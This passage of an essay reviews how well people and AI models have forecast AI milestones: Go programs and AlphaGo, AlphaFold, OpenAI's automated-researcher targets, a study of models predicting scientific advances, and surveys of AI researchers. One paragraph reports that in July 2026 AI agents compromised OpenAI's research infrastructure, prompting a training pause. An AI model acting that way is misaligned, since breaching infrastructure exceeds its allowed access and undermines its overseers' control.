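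In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it would take maybe ten years for a program to beat a top player. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave about the same date that year. He wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Bostrom's rate is the usual estimate, so he must have assumed a gap of about ten ranks, roughly twice what the ratings implied. Counting each professional rank as a full amateur rank would produce such an error, since professional ranks are much closer together.

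At a conference early in 2015, Miles Brundage, who studied how to measure AI progress, asked Michael Bowling how long it would take AI to play Go at a superhuman level. Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. Brundage published the answer only after AlphaGo's first win, so this account relies on Brundage's memory.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied | Compared with March 2016 |
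|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | Perhaps 100 years or longer | 2097 or later | About 80 years too late |
| 2007 | Hsu | Within 10 years | By 2017 | Within the limit |
| 2011 | Yamashita | 4 years | 2015 | About 1 year too early |
| 2012 | One man at the Turing centenary | Less than 10 years | Before mid-2022 | Within the limit |
| 2014 | Coulom | Maybe 10 years | 2024 | About 8 years too late |
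| 2014 | Bostrom | About a decade | 2024 | About 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Bowling | 5 years at most | By 2020 | Within the limit |

The forecasts that came true mostly gave a limit, which is easier to get right than a single year. Bowling's, for example, would have been correct if the win had come at any time up to 2020. None of the seven forecasters is known to have given a probability, so their forecasts can't be given a Brier score. People also searched for these forecasts after AlphaGo had made them interesting, and a badly wrong prediction by a famous person is more likely to be repeated than a dull one that was nearly right.

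### The matches with Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the European champion, to its London office for a private match on October 5–9, 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. But he held only the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, and one critic pointed out that he was ranked 633rd in the world.

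DeepMind kept the result secret until January 27, 2016, when it also announced a match against Lee Sedol for March. People then had about six weeks to make predictions with the main evidence available. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee Sedol because AlphaGo lacked experience, but thought a program could beat the top humans within a year or two. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst.

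The public did slightly better. On the day before the first game, participants on the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match, and those on Metaculus, a similar platform, gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. AlphaGo won the first three games and the match 4–1, so a 65% forecast had a Brier score of about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for Hajin Lee's even odds.

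In May 2017 AlphaGo also won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses that year as the date when programs became better than any human, though she is cautious because winning a short match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. But in October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the one Ke Jie faced in 89 games out of 100, which leaves little doubt about the year.

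The milestone could therefore be October 2015, March 2016 or May 2017, depending on whether a forecaster meant beating a professional, a player of Lee's standing or the world number one. The choice of date hardly changes how accurate Hut's forecast was, but it affects whether Yamashita's forecast of 2015 was exactly right or two years early.

### What the ratings implied in 2012

Amateur Go players progress through kyu grades and then dan grades. One rank equals about one handicap stone, so a 5-dan player can give a 3-dan player two free moves and still have an even game. This makes the scale unusually convenient for measuring progress.

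Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for MIRI, collected the available ratings and found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The best recent data came from KGS, where a program called Zen19 had gained close to one dan a year since 2009. In June 2012, the month of the Turing centenary, it was at about 5 dan. The best humans were less than five stones above that. If *g* is the gap in stones and *r* the yearly gain, the program reaches the top after *g*/*r* years:

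mid-2012 + 5 stones ÷ 1 stone per year = mid-2017

The gap was a little under five stones, so the date should be slightly earlier. AlphaGo beat Lee about 15 months before mid-2017 and beat Ke Jie almost exactly on the predicted date.

The inputs are rough. Rating systems disagree, which adds an error of one or two stones to the gap. The predicted date ranges from mid-2015 for a gap of three stones to mid-2019 for a gap of seven. The rate of improvement is also uncertain, and at 0.8 stones a year, a gap of five stones wouldn't close until the autumn of 2018. Programs on KGS could run on any hardware, and their owners tended to use better machines for important contests, so the ratings partly reflected what the owners were willing to spend. Grace also reports that David Fotland, the author of a leading Go program, considered the data from before the KGS years poor.

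Progress was also uneven. Until 2000 a yearly contest matched the best program against strong teenage players, with prizes for winning at smaller and smaller handicaps. The winning handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but another time it stayed the same for three years. A forecaster in 2012 who had allowed for all this might reasonably have said 2017, give or take several years. That range would still have ruled out most of the dates offered at the Turing centenary.

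The calculation above was made after the event, when it was easy to know which trend to extend and which program to start from. Yamashita and Bostrom each extended the trend beforehand, and their dates were nine years apart. By 2014 the trend looked less reliable, because Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto reported that progress had slowed over the past few years. Coulom, who knew the programs well, may have based his forecast on this slower rate.

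### Whether AlphaGo was ten years ahead of its time

DeepMind presented the result as a leap. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought it "at least a decade away", and Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also saw a jump of about a decade. He took this as support for his long-held view that AI systems can gain ability very suddenly.

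The announcement named no experts. Many people agreed with it once the news was out. Toby Manning, who refereed the match with Fan, said Go players had expected to wait another ten years or so. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, had thought five to ten. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that her field hadn't expected the result so soon, and Victoria Krakovna said that many experts hadn't expected it within the decade. These people were clearly surprised, but they were recalling their expectations after learning the result, and some may have been repeating a figure already in the news. The ten-year forecasts written before the match are Coulom's and Bostrom's.

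Yudkowsky's case depends partly on his memory of how surprised the forecasters were. He later recalled that superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only about a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had agreed with them and lost money. But the forecasts on the two platforms were 64% and 65%. Yudkowsky replied that the platforms were open to anyone, whereas he meant superforecasters in particular. He may be right, but there is no published average for that group. Forecasters had raised their estimates sharply in January, when they heard about the win over Fan, so the surprise was real even if he misremembered when it came. Part of the surprise was about timing, because the Metaculus question covered only 2016. Someone could have expected a breakthrough within a few years and still given a low probability for that one year.

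Brundage challenged the claim of a ten-year jump shortly before the match with Lee. He knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts about the future of Go programs, and he and others had disagreed with Coulom at the time. He also argued that a fair comparison has to account for the resources behind each program. Grace had found that most Go programs were written by individuals, pairs and university groups. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, including several experts on computer Go, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. No earlier Go program was reported to use nearly as much hardware. In DeepMind's tests, changing only the hardware raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength.

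Brundage added that other programs were improving quickly for the same reason. A Facebook program had gained two or three ranks within a few months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Someone comparing AlphaGo with the programs of early 2015 would therefore credit DeepMind with some progress that the whole field was making.

DeepMind's published results allow a rough check on both sides. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When Silver and colleagues gave the opponents four free moves, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. They equate a 79% win rate with a lead of about one amateur rank. The four free moves are worth about four more, so AlphaGo was about five ranks ahead of the best commercial programs, or five years of progress at the historical rate. The version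 that ran on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which adds about one more rank. The total is about six years of normal progress, a large jump but well short of a decade.

The big cluster therefore accounts for only about one of the six ranks. Brundage's point about hardware still partly holds, because the single machine already had 48 processors and eight graphics processors, and equal thinking time isn't the same as equal computing power. His suggestion that DeepMind's large collection of human games might explain some of the strength has held up less well, because the version that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 learned entirely by playing against itself and was stronger than all its predecessors. The need for enormous hardware also fell quickly. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that a successor, AlphaZero, reached the level of that self-taught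 version a year later with an eighth of the computation.

AlphaGo was about six ranks stronger than the programs of 2015, which equals about six years of progress at the old rate of one stone a year. It was only about a year ahead of the long-term trend, probably because programs had fallen behind that rate after 2012. AlphaGo made up the lost ground and a little more. Zen, which appears to be the work of one programmer, probably reached the level of the best humans around 2018, so DeepMind's extra people and computers may have brought the date forward by about two years.

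Those two years depended on a large company deciding to spend money on Go, which nobody could have predicted from a graph of ratings. But game-AI researchers at a meeting about a year before AlphaGo's debut generally thought that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Coulom's estimate of ten years might have been sensible if the field had stayed as small as it was in 2014.

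## Predictions about scientific discovery

After AlphaGo's win in 2016, DeepMind started work on predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists already had a regular contest for this, with secret answers and a numerical score, so the record of progress is almost as clear as it is for Go. There is no such contest for science in general, and whether a forecast has come true often depends on what counts as a discovery.

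### Protein structure and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested every two years how well computers can work out the shape from the sequence. The organisers find proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published, and they send the competitors only the sequences. Independent assessors then lay each predicted shape over the measured one. They count the percentage of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom). The main score, GDT,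 is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

A prediction scores 70 if 40% of its amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8. The organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, since measurements also contain errors.

The hardest category, free modelling, covers proteins that don't resemble any known structure. From 2006 to 2016 the best group's median score in this category stayed between roughly 30 and 40. Towards the end of that period, comparing versions of the same protein from many species began to help. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a matching mutation in the other, so the comparison gives clues about which parts are close together.

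DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold used a neural network to estimate the distance between every pair of amino acids from such clues. It then adjusted the protein's shape until it fitted those distances. In December 2018 it won the contest with a median of nearly 60 in free modelling. DeepMind redesigned the program for the 2020 contest so that a single network produced the positions of the atoms directly. Its median rose to 87 in free modelling and 92.4 over all the proteins.

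The result surprised specialists, though most of the evidence for this came afterwards, as it did for Go. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, told *Science* in 2020 that he had never expected to see it in his lifetime. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said in a comment published in DeepMind's own announcement that it had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

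The 2018 result, which was public, had already made an expectation of "decades" out of date. Anyone extending the nearly flat scores of 2006 to 2016 would have had little reason to expect a score of 87 this century. But a straight line through the 2016 and 2018 scores reaches 87 around the end of 2021, only a year later than AlphaFold did. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and a cautious biologist could have dismissed 2018 as a one-off, but the result should still have led most people to expect a much earlier date.

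AlphaFold's success is weak evidence about general research ability, because people had already done the parts of the research hardest to automate. They had chosen the problem and agreed on how to score predictions. Experimenters had spent five decades measuring well over 100,000 protein structures, which DeepMind used to train the program. The organisers then tested AlphaFold on proteins whose structures they already had. It can't propose a different question or design an experiment.

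AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, most of which nobody had measured. These predictions are new knowledge, but they all answer the same question. AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it, so whether it solved "the protein folding problem" depends on how the problem is defined. Like Deep Blue, it showed that a difficult task needed less general intelligence than many people had assumed.

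David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design and structure prediction (Manyika 2026, *Introductory Notes*). Hassabis and Jumper had led the work on AlphaFold at DeepMind.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge and the developers' dates

In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist who ran Sony's computer science laboratories, proposed the much more general goal of building an AI system that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He later called this the Nobel Turing Challenge and set 2050 as the target. The system would have to be highly autonomous, so a program that helps human prizewinners, as AlphaFold did, wouldn't be enough. Kitano also asked whether such a system would work like an excellent human scientist or do science in a quite different way.

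Kitano suspected that machines would do science differently from people. People can read only a tiny part of the literature, and they have to guess which questions are worth asking. A machine might instead generate and test enormous numbers of hypotheses, including many that no scientist would bother with. This would avoid the need to choose worthwhile questions, but only where testing a hypothesis takes little time and money. Kitano gave 2050 as a goal rather than as a median forecast. He had done the same with RoboCup, which he helped found and whose organisers want robots to beat the human football world champions by the middle of the century.

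OpenAI set much nearer dates. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Altman gave no numerical probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score.

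OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first target. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition the announcement is credible. In mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, whereas before June it had used less agent time than human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. One team had stopped holding help sessions for colleagues with technical problems because attendance had fallen so far.

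But these figures mostly measure how much researchers use the agents. Success rates are more informative, and they are mixed. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said in late September that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help (Constantin, 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*). In November the company put the figure at 46% for delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, 2026, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*). Success varies widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

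Whether the first forecast came true therefore depends on the success rate required, which OpenAI's definition doesn't specify. The forecast came true if the agents only had to complete some multi-day tasks under supervision, but not if they had to finish most day-long tasks alone. The lenient reading is reasonable because human interns need supervision too. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. However, OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and declared success. It also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded the uncertain cases, which could have made the measured rates too high or too low.

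The target for March 2028 is harder because it involves more of the judgement that people still provide. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff set the research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up a system. Very little of what the agents produced in August was high-level planning. Agents may finish twice as many assigned tasks without getting better at choosing the tasks themselves.

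The second date also depends on the limits OpenAI places on its own research. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. After more restrictions in August, the computing power used for this training on Astra, its most advanced class of models, fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the computing power Astra had lost, so the restrictions mostly redirected research rather than stopping it. A longer pause could delay an automated researcher in a way that trends in models' abilities would not predict.

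Other developers have made broader predictions. According to Gizmodo, Elon Musk said late in 2024 that he expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. This did not happen. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. "More intelligent than any single human" would ordinarily rule out such gaps, although the same systems had reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems and could meet some definitions of intelligence.

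In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that an AI system working with humans would make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within 12 months, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. Nobody can score this yet, and it may be hard to score even after May 2027. A generous judge could say that AlphaFold had already met the description in 2020, while waiting for an actual prize might take decades, and the prize might never come.

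### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect by 2030

Most of Clark's colleagues share his optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI this way. The staff's date is about twenty years before Kitano's target.

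The two polls used very different samples. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, reports that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but weighting can't correct for every difference between people who join such panels and people who don't. The staff figure comes from an unweighted internal poll of 1,334 employees from all departments.

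Adults could also answer "don't know", whereas employees could only skip a question. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of adults chose "don't know", and the researchers excluded them from the percentages. If the same range applies to the Nobel question, the 39% falls to between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 percentage points.

Both groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, so they disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. The staff were also more likely to say that AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less (59%, against 26% of adults who use AI at work). Employees at an AI company see more of the technology, which might make them better forecasters, although Herbert Simon knew his own programs better than almost anyone and still got his dates wrong. Such a company, like the field as a whole, also attracts optimists,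 and its employees have a financial interest in its success.

The 91% is the share of employees who answered yes, not the probability of a discovery. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had a 60% chance, all of them might answer yes, and the group would look certain. Public opinion also seems unsettled. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any item. Forecasts of an event four years away should rarely move that much in a month without important news, although there was plenty of AI news that September.

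### Forecasting thousands of smaller advances

A single large milestone can show only whether a forecaster was right once. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They wanted to know whether AI models could predict advances that came after their knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Most of the advances in the natural sciences came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI came from lists of prominent papers and from benchmark results.

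They turned the advances into three types of question that have a definite answer:

- Yes/no questions asked whether someone would achieve a particular result by a given date. For some of them, the researchers altered the real finding so that the correct answer became no.
- Multiple-choice questions described a problem and asked which of four approaches would solve it.
- Date questions asked for the month in which the advance would become public.

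A fourth type asked models to write out their own solution to the problem.

To find out whether the questions were too hard, Wu and colleagues gave people and OpenAI's GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People answered 73.0% of the yes/no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly, barely better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people scored 67.0% and GPT-4o scored 40.0%.

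On dates, people scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that is *t* months off scores e^(−0.1*t*). If every answer had been off by the same amount, those scores would mean errors of about 4.3 months for people and 6.2 months for GPT-4o.

The people may have had an unfair advantage, because they took part after many of the advances had already happened. The researchers asked them to skip anything they recognised, but someone might half-remember a result without realising it. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, with training data that ended in October 2023. Wu and colleagues tested newer models on the full collection but didn't compare them with people. Each model in the table answered questions about advances after its own cutoff, so the rows cover different periods.

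| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Yes/no correct | Multiple choice correct | Median error on dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months too late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months too late |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months too late |

The newer models were much better at recognising which approach would work, but no better at predicting whether the advance would happen. Always answering no to the second question would have been right 57% of the time. Searching the web for material from before its cutoff raised GPT-5.4's date score on later advances by only 0.07. Removing the date restriction, which let it find the published results, added another 0.44.

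All six models in the study gave dates that were too late on average, partly because the date questions covered only advances that had already happened. GPT-5.4 was predicting events from the seven months after its cutoff, so a guess dated after the cutoff could be at most about seven months too early but any amount too late.

One example shows how this can penalise sensible reasoning. GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would find, by December 2025, a particular type of compound that strengthens the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no, because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then, and guessed November 2029. A paper reporting this finding came out in December 2025. Nobody wrote questions about the thousands of equally specific findings that didn't appear that month.

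Wu and colleagues also wrote questions about events that hadn't happened yet, which avoids the problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, sooner than any of the models had predicted. This is only one question, but it suggests that the models' late dates aren't entirely due to how the researchers chose the advances.

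### Why laboratory discoveries are harder to date than proofs

The models' date scores were also much better for AI, at 0.481, than for biology (0.272), physics (0.236) or chemistry (0.198). AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers and often publish within weeks. Laboratory scientists have to wait for cells to grow or equipment to arrive, and a trial of a new drug can take years.

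Faster thinking therefore helps less in a laboratory. Suppose a project takes three months of reading, planning and analysis and nine months of experiments. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project still takes 9.3 months instead of 12. AI can save more time by choosing better experiments, so that fewer of them fail, but a forecaster would have to estimate that effect separately. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) found from 207,000 research sessions that scientists use AI much more for some research tasks than for others. This makes it hard to infer AI's effect on a whole project from its effect on one step. OpenAI's dates are for research on AI itself, where experiments are unusually fast, so chemists may have to wait much longer even if the company meets those dates.

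Confirming a discovery also takes time. A laboratory result may be a fluke or a mistake, so other groups have to repeat it. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 Nobel Prize in medicine for reporting that a parasitic worm caused cancer in rats, and later researchers found that he was wrong. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, and the theorem then stays proved. When Hassabis suggested in 2025 that AI might soon help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, mathematicians already knew which statements needed proving.

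It is also harder to say who made the discovery. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that Adam, a robot they had built, had formed hypotheses about which yeast genes make certain enzymes and tested them by experiment. If any new finding counts, a machine had made a scientific discovery on its own by then, although people had chosen the field and supplied the background knowledge. AlphaFold's predictions were far more important, but they relied on decades of measurements by thousands of biologists. The Nobel committees can't credit everyone involved in such work, because each science prize can go to at most three people.

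A discovery's importance often becomes clear only decades later. John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments they did in the mid-1980s, while Hassabis and Jumper waited only four years for their prize. An AI discovery from 2029 might therefore win a prize in 2033 or in 2069, so people may still disagree in 2030 about whether Anthropic's staff or the public made the better forecast.

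## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed authors of machine-learning papers several times since 2016, asking mostly the same questions. Respondents predicted when AI would reach several milestones in Go and mathematics, and AI has since reached some of them.

### Who answered

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited all 1,634 authors from the previous year's meetings of NIPS and ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, to take the first round of the survey, and 352 replied (21%). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes this round. In summer 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17%). For the October 2023 round, it added four more publication venues and paid respondents $50 each, and 2,778 people replied (15% of those with working addresses). Grace and colleagues published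 the 2022 and 2023 results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

There has been at least one later round. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), AlexChalk asked about newer work, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

Most invitees didn't respond, so the answers could come from an unusual minority. In 2023 industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the sample, because only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. But this also means that few had a carefully worked-out date to report. Respondents were invited because they had published on machine learning, so most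 of them probably knew little about research in mathematics.

In the 2016 survey, the region where respondents had gone to college predicted when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task, but seniority and citations did not. The combined estimate was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. If these dates came mainly from technical knowledge, seniority and citations should have predicted them better than region did.

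### From individual answers to one date

Each respondent considered four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32 (39 in 2023). AI Impacts defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

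Both versions produce three points per person, each linking a year to a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, using the gamma distribution, which has one parameter for the curve's shape and another for how far it stretches in time. Suppose that Fⱼ(*t*) is the probability that person *j*'s curve gives to the task being feasible within *t* years. The group's probability is the average over all *n* people:

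F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] ÷ *n*

The group's median date is the year when this average reaches 50%. If three people put the chance that a task will be feasible within 20 years at 90%, 50% and 4%, the average is 48%, so the median date is a little more than 20 years away.

Other ways of combining the same answers give different dates. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, instead took the median of each of the two parameters, partly to reduce the influence of extreme answers. For the 2016 survey, this moves the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task only from 2061 to 2058. But the date for an AI-written *New York Times* best-seller is 2049 in the original paper and 2059 in theirs, apparently only because of the different method.

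Neither method can represent the view that something may never happen, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. When respondents wrote "never" in 2023, AI Impacts recorded the answer as 100 million years. It also discarded answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is inconsistent because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20.

Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. A single date also conceals how much the experts disagree. In his reanalysis, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

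### Forecasts for Go and mathematics

The table lists the median dates for four milestones. The counts for 2016 include both versions of the question, and each task in 2023 received around 250 answers. The 2022 dates come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*. They seem to be based only on people who were asked for years rather than probabilities, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2016 and 2023 dates.

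| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2034 (42 answers) | 2032 | 2033 or earlier | No known demonstration |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 (45 answers) | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Reached by November 2025 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for a top journal, including thinking of the theorems | 2059 (31 answers) | 2037 | 2045 | Partly reached |
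| Solve a long-standing open problem from a list without further human input | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

The Go milestone is unusually demanding because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the first survey. AI Impacts told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's life. The milestone is also hard to score. If a lab could build a program that learns as quickly as a person but had no reason to try, the definition of "feasible" would still count the milestone as reached.

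The Putnam is a yearly contest for North American undergraduates, with a maximum score of 120. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 on the 2024 problems. The best human entrant scored 90. The result came about 25 years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey.

The Putnam result also fell outside the respondents' stated uncertainty. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives separate results for the two versions of the question. The median respondent asked for years gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2051 and 90% by 2071, so the result came about six years before the 80% interval began. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 5% chance within ten years, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.90. Only 45 people answered the Putnam question across both versions, so each median probably rests on about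 20 answers.

Whether AI has reached the milestone for publishable theorems depends on how strictly one reads it. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems good enough for any top journal, but the milestone also requires them to come up with the theorems, and to do so routinely and autonomously. Even the paper that Feng and colleagues classed as essentially autonomous that March answered questions that people had posed. The 2059 forecast could still be right for the whole milestone, although the proofs came more than 30 years earlier.

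The 2023 respondents forecast when AI would solve famous open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved three years after the survey and 24 years before the respondents' median date. A strict judge would still have to check whether people had given the system any input beyond the list of problems, but the forecast was far too late on any ordinary reading.

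### How the wording changed the dates

Forecasts for the Go milestone differed by more than 30 years depending on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 8.5, or around the end of 2024. Those asked for probabilities gave medians of 10% within ten years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 50. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in the late 2050s. If the milestone is still out of reach, the first group was too optimistic, but the second group's date is still decades away. The combined date of 2034 isn't close to the median forecast of either group.

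The same difference appears in most of the questions. In 2016, respondents asked for a number of years expected an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task after 40 years, but those asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 40 years. In 2023, the first group expected an even chance after 17 years and the second after 34. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in their 2019 survey, in which respondents asked for years gave estimates 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities.

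One exception was the question about a song that expert listeners couldn't tell from a new Taylor Swift song. The probability group gave it a 60% chance within ten years, compared with 50% from the other group. Nobody knows which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

In 2016, the median forecasts for when AI would prove publishable theorems were 10 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and 90 years for a 90% chance. The match between years and percentages may be a coincidence, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, but one would expect it from people who had no clear idea of the date and answered out of habit.

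Wording affects forecasts of general human-level AI even more. AI Impacts asked most respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the rest the same question about every occupation.

| Median date in the survey of | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

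A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents should therefore expect all occupations to be automated before all tasks are, or at about the same time. Instead, they put it 69 years later in the 2023 survey and more than a century later in the 2022 survey. Among people asked for probabilities in the 2016 survey, the median chance of full automation within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

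Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. People asked the occupation question had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. These concrete examples may have made full automation seem harder. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible.

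AI Impacts asked about proving theorems as a task. If it had asked when machines could replace mathematicians, respondents would probably have given a much later date. A chart in the 2016 paper puts tasks and occupations on one timeline, with AI research long after mathematical research. AI Impacts warns readers not to conclude from this that AI research is harder, since "AI research" there refers to a job and "mathematical research" to a task.

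In a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% would take 15 more at the same rate. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the question about tasks than to the 93 years from the question about occupations. This is mild evidence for the earlier date, but an average area of AI reaching human level isn't the same as machines doing everything.

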